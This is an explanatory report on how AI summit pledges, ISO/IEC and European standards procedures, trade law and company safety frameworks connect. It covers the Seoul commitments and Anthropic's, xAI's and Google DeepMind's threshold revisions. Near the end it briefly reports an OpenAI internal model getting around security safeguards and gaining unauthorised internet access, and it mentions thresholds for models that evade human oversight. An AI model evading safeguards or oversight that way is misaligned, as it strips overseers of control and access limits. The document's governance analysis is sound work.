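# International AI safety standards: how summit pledges, technical standards bodies and regulation connect

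## What pledges, standards and laws are, and how one acquires the force of another

AI safety standards are texts that set out how developers should build, test and manage AI systems to avoid serious harm. The phrase commonly covers documents that differ widely in legal force. Governments and companies make summit pledges, which are voluntary commitments made at international meetings, with no legal penalty for breaking them. Committees of experts write technical standards, which a company may ignore unless a law or contract refers to them. Legislatures pass laws, and a regulator can fine a company that breaks them or keep its product off the market.

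Suppose a company promises to test its next model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Someone has to choose the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use, the people who grade the answers and the score that would be worrying. If the company makes all these choices itself, it can technically keep its promise with a test that no model would fail.

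The first international answer, from a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, left most of the choice with the company. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a session of leaders and AI companies, gives developers the responsibility to devise and run safety tests, and governments the responsibility to ensure that outside evaluations also take place. The governments present planned to work towards common testing methods and to develop "in due course shared standards".

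### Who can do what

Four kinds of actor have a hand in turning such a plan into something a company must obey.

A summit can move fast and put rivals' names on one page. Its participants cannot bind anyone, themselves included.

AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced models and develop evaluation methods. Britain and the United States both announced one during the Bletchley summit. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the American institute was to turn an existing government risk framework into concrete evaluation steps, while the British one was to examine and test new types of AI. Seven leading laboratories agreed to let the British institute test their next models before release. This access was voluntary, and an institute with no legal powers cannot stop a release because of poor test results. Brookings' *The Bletchley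 Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) states that the institutes are not regulators, and that a network of them needs agreed risk thresholds and testing methods before it can do much for safety.

Standards bodies can supply that agreement. The two most important worldwide are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have their own, JTC 21, which writes standards for the EU AI Act. These committees can agree on a definition or procedure in enough detail for an engineer to follow, but they have no inspectors and cannot punish anyone.

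Regulators can punish violations, though only within their own territory, and the laws they enforce tend to contain little engineering detail. For example, Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point to the Act's requirements that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system and that training data have "appropriate statistical properties". The Act does not specify which properties are appropriate or how much oversight is effective, and legislators expected standards to supply those details.

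### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

| Summit | Asked of governments | Asked of companies | Asked of standards bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Build public capacity to test models; see that outside evaluations happen | Devise and run safety tests | No task; governments plan shared standards "in due course" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Help identify thresholds for severe risk; link up safety institutes | Publish safety frameworks | No task; leaders intend to promote international standards |
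| Paris, February 2025 | Widen access to AI; study its effects on energy and jobs | Nothing new on testing | No task |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Share tools, benchmarks and skills through voluntary platforms | Evaluate models in more languages | No task |

The right-hand column is nearly empty. Governments at the first two summits said they wanted standards, but the government texts from all four summits assign no drafting work to any standards body.

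The Bletchley summit produced two texts with different signatories. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU, including China and the United States, agreed that developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. Only ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies backed the chair's statement on testing, and China was not among them.

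Six months later, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In its annex, they said they intended to "promote the development and adoption of international standards" and aimed to build a network of institutes "among key partners". Ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. Sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks setting out which capabilities they test for and what they will do about dangerous results.

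The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, contains no thresholds. It "notes" the earlier voluntary commitments and then covers access, energy and jobs. Business Standard (2025) reported that fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, while the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

The United States and the United Kingdom both rejoined for the New Delhi Declaration. The text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 endorsing countries, including China. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, notes that this was the first of the four summits held in the Global South. The declaration is the weakest of the series. On safety, it recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools and benchmarks that the text labels voluntary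 and non-binding. Companies made separate commitments, which are also non-binding. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, single out the commitment to evaluate models in many languages as the first of its kind.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summit series as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI to AI's real-world impact. This shift meant that work on the shared standards envisaged in 2023 would have to happen outside the summits.

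### Five kinds of standard

"There is a standard for that" can mean several things, and some of them have little to do with whether a model is safe.

- **Terminology standards** fix what words mean. ISO/IEC 22989 defines terms such as "AI system" and "machine learning".
- **Management-system standards** tell an organisation how to run itself. ISO/IEC 42001 asks for policies, responsibilities and regular reviews covering its AI work.
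- **Process standards** describe the steps of a task. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks.
- **Test-method standards** lay down how to measure something. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers how to assess the performance of machine-learning classifiers.
- **Performance standards** state the result a product must reach. AI has few; IEEE 7001-2021, with five measurable tiers of transparency for autonomous systems, comes close.

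A firm can hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a dangerous model, because the auditor checks the firm's procedures rather than the model. Even a good test method only produces a number, and somebody still has to decide which number is too high. Pouget and Zuhdi observe that the tiers in IEEE 7001, for example, are not linked to a risk assessment, so a developer cannot tell from the standard which tier a product needs.

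Manufacturers in other industries have clearer requirements to follow than AI developers do. The European Commission has issued a specification for medical tests that detect conditions such as HIV. According to Pouget and Zuhdi, it sets the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, which metrics to record and the thresholds for acceptance. For AI, they cite a review by the Commission's research centre, which rated all eight of the promising AI standards it examined middling or poor for maturity and detail.

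Part of the explanation is technical. Engineers can take conventional software apart and check each component, but Pouget and Zuhdi compare a machine-learning system to a human body rather than an engine. Developers must rely on intensive testing and cannot be sure how the system will behave in a new situation. The main international standard for safety-critical software, IEC 61508, even recommends against AI in such systems. The other part is about authority. Committee members at CEN and CENELEC were reluctant to set acceptable levels of risk to fundamental rights because they felt they had neither the expertise nor the mandate. Consumer and civil rights groups agreed that such decisions belong to the democratic process. Pouget and Zuhdi were writing about the EU in 2024, but both obstacles apply at least as strongly to a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons.

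### How a committee reaches consensus

In ISO and IEC, each country's national standards body, such as the British Standards Institution, casts one vote after consulting companies, officials and others at home. The two organizations' joint directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) set out the procedure, which runs roughly as follows.

1. A proposal for a new standard goes to the committee's participating members for a vote, normally lasting 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to do the work.
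2. The experts write a draft in a working group. They act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries.
3. National bodies comment on the draft for at least eight weeks, and the group revises it until the committee's chair judges that consensus exists.
4. All national bodies vote on the result over 12 weeks.
5. If the text passes but needs technical changes, a final vote can follow. ISO gives this two months.

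"Consensus" here means general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests", and it does not require unanimity. The chair has to hear objectors out and try in good faith to meet their concerns, but the directives state that sustained opposition is not a veto. Objectors who lose can appeal.

To pass the vote in step 4, a text needs at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Countries outside the committee can decide a close vote because the second threshold includes their votes. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against. The text meets the two-thirds rule but fails because a third of the votes are negative. If ten countries that took no part in the drafting also vote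 yes, the negative share falls to a quarter and the text passes.

A committee that cannot agree on a standard may drop the project, redraft the text, or settle for a Technical Specification, a lesser document for subjects that are still developing. ISO and IEC chose a Technical Specification for their work on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

Steps 1, 3 and 4 take 32 weeks by default, not counting the time for writing. The search for agreement can also remove substance from a text. According to *Standard Setting* (Pouget, Holtman and Emborg, 2022), a working group in the similar European procedure may leave out material that has proved too controversial. The paper adds that the standards bodies don't pay the experts and that national committees typically charge a fee to take part. It reports the criticism that rich technology companies dominate as a result. Giving each country one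 vote does little to change who can afford to take part in drafting.

### Who checks

Conformity assessment is the separate procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product or organisation meets stated requirements, such as those in a standard. In the least demanding form, the maker checks its own work and signs a declaration. A customer may also inspect a supplier. In the most demanding form, an independent body tests or audits the product or organisation and then issues a certificate.

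Anyone can issue a certificate, so certifiers are themselves checked through accreditation. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent. Accreditors use ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories and ISO/IEC 42006 for firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. They need an agreed method to judge a laboratory by, so they cannot vouch for a laboratory that offers to test models for dangerous capabilities where no method for those tests has been agreed.

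### How a voluntary text gains force

The most direct way for a legislature to give a pledge or standard legal effect is to name it in a statute, as Texas did in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025. Under the act, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with a risk framework for generative AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or with another recognised framework. The act refers to the most recent version of the NIST document, so NIST can change what the defence requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. A legislature can prevent this by citing a dated edition, but it then has to amend the law to keep up with changes in the technology.

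The EU uses a gentler mechanism, the presumption of conformity. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard to support a law. They draft it, send it out for national comment, vote and publish. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Only this citation gives the standard legal effect. Pouget and colleagues explain that regulators and courts then presume that a product which meets the standard also meets the corresponding part of the law. Companies may ignore the standard and argue from the legal text alone. In practice, that costs more and is less certain to succeed, so it matters a great deal who writes harmonised standards (standards written at the Commission's request for this purpose). EN 18286, on quality management, is the first under the AI Act.

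A contract can make a standard binding without legislation. A hospital buying a diagnostic system can require a certificate in its tender showing that the system meets the standard, and a ministry can do the same for everything it buys. A supplier that then falls short is in breach of contract and may lose the sale or owe damages. The standard binds only those who sign the contract, though a buyer as large as a national government can set the terms for a whole market.

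A standard can also affect a company that never agreed to it, through a lawsuit. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence, though not conclusive, of what careful people in the trade do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case in 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though the trade had no general custom of carrying them. The judge reasoned that a whole industry can lag behind what prudence requires. An AI developer could therefore be found negligent even if it followed every published standard, and ignoring those standards would be evidence against it.

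### Trade law

The last route applies to governments. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have accepted the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which aims to stop countries from using product rules as disguised protectionism. Its Article 2.4, in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, applies when a country needs a technical regulation, meaning a mandatory rule about products, and a relevant international standard exists or is about to be completed. The country must then use the standard, or the relevant parts of it, as a basis for its regulation.

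A country may depart from the standard if following it would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" way to reach a legitimate aim, for example because of climate, geography or fundamental technological problems. Safety and national security are among the agreement's legitimate objectives, so a government that finds an AI standard too weak to protect its citizens can argue for departing from it, though it may have to defend that argument. In 2002 the EU lost a dispute with Peru over a rule that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species, because an international food standard allowed the name, with a qualifier, for others. The EU lost even though the WTO's appeal judges placed on Peru the burden of showing that the standard was effective and appropriate. Governments that follow an international standard for a legitimate purpose get a presumption in their favour, much as companies do in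 the EU.

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000, the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for international standards. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* lists them as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the development dimension (attention to what poorer countries need to take part). The ISO/IEC procedure exists partly to satisfy these principles. Appeal judges applied them in a 2012 dispute over American "dolphin-safe" tuna labels. Mexico relied on a definition from a regional treaty group, but the judges refused to treat it as an international standard because countries could join the group only by invitation.

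An AI test method that a select group of safety institutes agrees among "key partners" would probably fail the openness requirement, however good the science. Once ISO and IEC adopt the same method, every WTO member has to take it into account when it regulates. Those who get a text through SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, therefore gain some influence over other countries' laws.

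The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade covers goods, so its hold on AI is uncertain. A car or medical device containing AI is plainly a good, but a chatbot used over the internet looks more like a service, and the separate WTO agreement on services gives international standards a much weaker role. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, a working paper, starts from the fact that AI is embedded in both goods and services. Locks (2023), a set of slides on trade policy and AI, links AI to eight WTO agreements and initiatives. Soprana's thesis on services finds some uncertainty about how rules negotiated in the early 1990s apply to AI, and eTrade for all's *Why AI is the new frontier global trade must learn to cross* suggests that the WTO committee on technical barriers may need a wider scope.

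Azevedo (2025), in *From transparency to standards*, is more hopeful, arguing that governments already use the committee to examine one another's draft AI rules before they take effect, and that international standards are becoming more relevant to laws such as the EU AI Act. That seems right for AI inside products. It helps less with frontier models, where many of the new duties concern what a company must publish or report and are hard to see as rules about a product's characteristics. Enforcement is also weak, because only governments can bring a WTO case and the body that heard appeals stopped working in December 2019.

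### Four points of comparison

A summit communiqué and a European quality standard are very different documents, but they can be compared on four points: who wrote the text, what anyone can measure against it, who checks, and what happens if someone fails to meet it. The British government, as chair, wrote the Bletchley statement on testing for a session with other governments and the companies that would have to run the tests. The statement contains no test, score or threshold to measure a company against. Governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, but the statement named no checker and set no date. A company that tested nothing would have faced no penalty under it.

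## The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024

The Bletchley statement asked companies to test their models but set no threshold for judging the results. Six months later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to set thresholds themselves. The British and South Korean governments announced the agreement on 21 May 2024. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nine are American, and the rest come from Canada, China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

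Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. On 7 February, days before that deadline, the UK government added four signatories to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total to 20. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

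### What the companies promised

The policy archive AGORA (2024) holds a copy of the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes".

Five of the eight commitments fall under the first outcome, risk management. Companies undertake to assess a frontier model's risks before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company must explain how it chose the thresholds and give examples of situations that would cross them. It should also take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. Paragraph III requires it to describe how its safeguards will keep risk below the thresholds. If they can't, the companies commit in Paragraph IV "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

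Thresholds may refer to a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. A footnote adds that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

The second outcome, accountability, is a single paragraph on internal governance that requires companies to assign roles and provide enough resources to keep the promises above. The third, transparency, requires them to publish information on how they are carrying out the commitments, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive details, and to share more with their governments. They must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking adherence, so a company could meet this requirement by reporting that none do.

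Each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether the remaining risk stays below them. The commitments designate no outside checker and set no penalty. They also allow a company's approach to "evolve" if the company publishes the change and its reasons. Several signatories later changed their approaches, but not all of them met this condition.

### If-then commitments

The frameworks follow a pattern that Anthropic introduced in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic (2026), the principle is that the company must apply stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain capability level.

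In practice, a developer starts with a hazard, such as help with biological weapons, and works out what ability a model would need to contribute to it. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the developer tests each new model for signs of it. A model that reaches the threshold needs tighter security to protect its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and stronger safeguards against misuse, such as filters that block dangerous answers. If the developer can't put these in place, it withholds the model.

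A company can make such a promise without knowing when a dangerous capability will arrive, and it pays for expensive safeguards only once it needs them. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, defining the second and third in detail and leaving the fourth and above largely undefined, expecting to complete them later. In May 2025 it activated the third level for the first time, mainly because of chemical and biological risks.

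To check an if-then commitment, outsiders need to be able to measure both the "if" and the "then". The "if" is a result on a capability test. The "then" is a result for the safeguards, such as a success rate below 1% for attempts to trick the model into a forbidden answer. The frameworks are mostly weak on the capability results and specify almost no safeguard results.

### Three thresholds for cyberattacks

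The thresholds can differ widely, as those for cyberattack capability show. The table gives these thresholds from the 2025 versions of three frameworks. It draws on the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) and on *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI.

| Developer and version | Threshold | Response |
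|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High: the model could amplify existing routes to severe harm. Critical: it could open unprecedented new ones | High: security controls and safeguards. Critical: halt further development until safeguards meet a stricter standard |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | One cyber level, at which the model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" without mitigation | A recommended level of security, plus deployment measures that the company "may" include |
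| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 | The model would "uniquely enable" a listed scenario, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company | High: do not release. Critical: stop development |

OpenAI can release a model it rates "High" with the right safeguards, while Meta withholds a model with the same rating unless it can reduce the risk to "moderate", a term that Stelling and colleagues found Meta had not defined.

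Suppose a new model can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and a rival already sells one that can do the same. Meta could conclude that its model doesn't "uniquely" enable the attack and so hasn't reached the threshold. Google DeepMind also measures its levels against what is "widely available". OpenAI's definition of High has no such condition, so the model would probably qualify. However, a separate clause lets OpenAI consider competitors' practices when deciding which safeguards are enough.

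Companies also disagree about what counts as severe harm. OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI set its threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would far exceed xAI's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's. Google DeepMind left "severe harm" undefined. In 2025, Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities and noted only that it was assessing them.

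### Who published

Three companies published frameworks before the Seoul commitments: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, a few days before the summit. Magic and Naver published theirs in mid-2024. Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI followed in early 2025, around the Paris deadline, though xAI published only a draft then and finalized it that August.

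That makes 12 of the 20 signatories that had published. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that had not, including all three Chinese ones. Stelling and colleagues name six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The other two must be IBM and Samsung. Publishing a document by the deadline was the easiest commitment to verify, and the two-fifths of signatories that missed it faced no formal penalty.

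### What the compliance studies measured

Stelling and colleagues graded the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria from 0 to 100%, a second scored those on governance, and two others checked all 780 scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42 with 24%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place with caution.

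The study's "peer ceiling" is a fairer benchmark than nuclear power for an industry this young. A company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore have promised much more by adopting commitments that other companies had already made.

Several results bear directly on the Seoul text. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative capability thresholds, and typically used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. No company scored above 10% for measurable targets on its safeguards against misuse. Hardly any described taking outside advice on how much risk to accept, although paragraph II calls for it. The best four scored only 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short. One of them, xAI, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down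 the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". It is hard to see how anyone could assess whether a company had breached such a threshold, as the Seoul footnote requires.

The study covers what companies wrote, so scores depend on the quality of a company's document rather than how careful the company is. The choice of evidence also changes the ranking. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this study, but the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more broadly, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

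The closest evidence on whether companies keep their promises concerns an older set, made to the White House from July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. These scores aren't comparable with SaferAI's, because a company that made a modest promise and kept it would score high in this study and low in SaferAI's. They do suggest that the largest developers keep voluntary promises better than the rest, though not fully.

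Nobody has yet systematically done the equivalent for the Seoul frameworks. Bengio and colleagues say this is because the frameworks are new, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. Vague wording also makes the task harder. According to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), grading commitments as written produces a result that is highly open to interpretation. The paper's alternatives are to translate each commitment into specific controls, as auditors do in finance, or into a scale of how mature the company's processes are.

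A few companies had arranged their own outside checks. G42 promised annual external audits. Anthropic promised a roughly annual review, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore confirm that the company had written a safety report, but not that the model was safe. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

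### Revisions

xAI's framework shows what can happen to a threshold when a model reaches it. The February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues, who report the sequence, also found that a commitment to have outside teams attack the safeguards had turned into a statement that xAI "may" give such teams unredacted documents. xAI may have had good reasons for the changes, but the study found no clear justification for them.

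Google DeepMind also loosened its wording. Version 3.0 merged version 2.0's two cyber thresholds, which had quantitative benchmarks, into one without numbers. For AI that speeds up AI research, it replaced the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress with the phrase "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also lets the company justify a deployment by the small amount of risk it would add to what competitors have already created. Stelling and colleagues again found no clear explanation, although the Seoul text requires one when a company changes its approach.

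Anthropic made the largest revision on 24 February 2026, when it released version 3.0 of its policy with a long explanation and dropped its commitment to pause. In earlier versions, the company had pledged not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. The new version lists measures that Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. A separate list of recommendations for the whole industry includes some former commitments, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

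Anthropic gave three reasons. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the result was still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The second reason was that governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that no single company could achieve some of the higher safeguards. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes its top security level as "currently not possible".

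Competition is a factor in all of this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

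Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI, narrowly side with Anthropic. They point out that the old pledge had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also credit the new version with some stronger duties. Anthropic must publish a report on overall risk every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and must try to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable. Their main worries are that other companies will copy the retreat without the added openness, and that Anthropic still largely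 evaluates its own work.

Their defence is persuasive as far as Anthropic's candour goes. Anthropic met the duty to explain a change, which xAI and Google DeepMind apparently did not. But it also removed the promise in paragraph IV from its framework. The Seoul text lets companies change how they meet the commitments, but it is doubtful that it lets them give one up, and no one has the authority to decide.

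Later events showed that the written trigger had little to do with actual pauses. Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. On 10 November the company declared that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research, which concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the declaration on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold.

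Then, on 30 November, Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented the delay as a precaution and said that no security incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic's delay came nine months after it deleted its promise to pause. The delay is an encouraging sign of the company's intentions, but outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy and can't use the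 policy to judge when it should end.

### Why common thresholds never came

In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* of 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU set out to identify shared thresholds for severe AI risk. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first agreement to develop such thresholds and gave AI help with biological and chemical weapons as an example of a severe risk. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) adds the example of models that evade human oversight, and reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

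The proposals that the ministers had hoped to have ready for Paris appeared neither there nor in New Delhi.

One problem was that the two Seoul texts depended on each other. The companies' thresholds were supposed to align with relevant international agreements, but no agreement on thresholds existed, and the ministers planned to work out thresholds together with the companies. Neither text assigned a standards body or any other organisation to produce a draft, so when the French hosts shifted the focus of the next summit, there was no committee to continue the work.

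The science was also less ready than the ministers assumed when they set their timetable. If Anthropic, with full access to its own models and a laboratory trial, could not tell whether those models had crossed its biological threshold, 27 governments were unlikely to agree on a threshold within nine months. And each company had a commercial reason to avoid a fixed number. Stelling and colleagues report the Frontier Model Forum's argument that static thresholds could put a developer at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Several companies therefore tied their own thresholds or safeguards to what competitors do. If one lowers its safeguards, the others can lower theirs and still comply with their own frameworks.

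### Should companies set their own thresholds?

One argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that they know their models best and can act quickly. A developer can test a model long before outsiders see it, and it knows best which tests have become too easy for the model. It can also rewrite a framework in weeks, while the votes and comment periods for an ISO standard alone take months. Self-set thresholds have also affected what developers do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models as a precaution, because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold.

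These are good reasons to let companies design tests and propose thresholds, but much weaker reasons to let them decide how much risk everyone else should bear. xAI has no special knowledge of power grids that would explain why it draws the line at $1 billion while OpenAI draws it at hundreds of billions. The companies made different judgements about acceptable harm, and the people who would suffer that harm had no part in them. Speed also helps a company loosen a threshold as much as tighten one, as xAI showed within six months.

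The Seoul frameworks are not standards, because they don't let an outsider apply the same measure to two products and they don't stay fixed when a product fails to meet them. Laws in California and elsewhere have since required large developers to have frameworks. This makes a framework harder to ignore, but it doesn't by itself make two companies' thresholds comparable.

Some of the companies now want more than thresholds they set themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and would limit how fast AI can improve AI. On the same day, according to Lotz, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models.

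## The international network of AI safety institutes and its joint tests

Holding several developers to the same safety standard requires tests that give the same result whoever runs them. Nine countries and the EU have worked on this problem since 2024 through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The Network can't impose requirements on companies. Its most useful findings so far show how easily competent laboratories get different scores from the same model.

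### From San Francisco to San Diego

The Network grew out of a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, annexed to the Seoul Declaration. Its members first met in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with the United States as chair. They were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The membership has not changed since and does not include China. Kenya joined without having signed the Seoul text, while Germany and Italy signed it but have no seats of their own.

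NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists the members' four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and global inclusion and information sharing. The members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible.

In December 2025 the network's members met in San Diego, renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made the UK its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a renewed focus on measurement, so that the science can keep pace with the technology. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) places it in a wider pattern of AI bodies removing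 "safety" from their names. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. That June, the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which develops guidelines on AI security and helps industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

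The new name describes what governments with these different priorities could still agree on. The 2024 mission statement had referred to a common understanding of "AI safety risks and mitigations". Two governments can agree on how to measure whether a model writes working malware without agreeing on how worried to be or what its developer should do. The focus on measurement probably made it easier for the United States to stay, but it also moved the Network further from the question of how much risk is too much, which ministers had raised in Seoul.

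### One model, three scores

The Network has run three joint exercises, the last in two parts. The institutes ran them to improve test methods and did not try to rank models.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Test items | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 in one of the tests | Three public benchmarks | Automatic, against known answers |
| Languages, February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language | One AI judge, plus humans |
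| Agents: data leakage and fraud, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Two AI judges, plus humans |
| Agents: cybersecurity, July 2025 | Two, unnamed | English | 119 tasks, ten attempts each | Automatic, by finding a hidden string |

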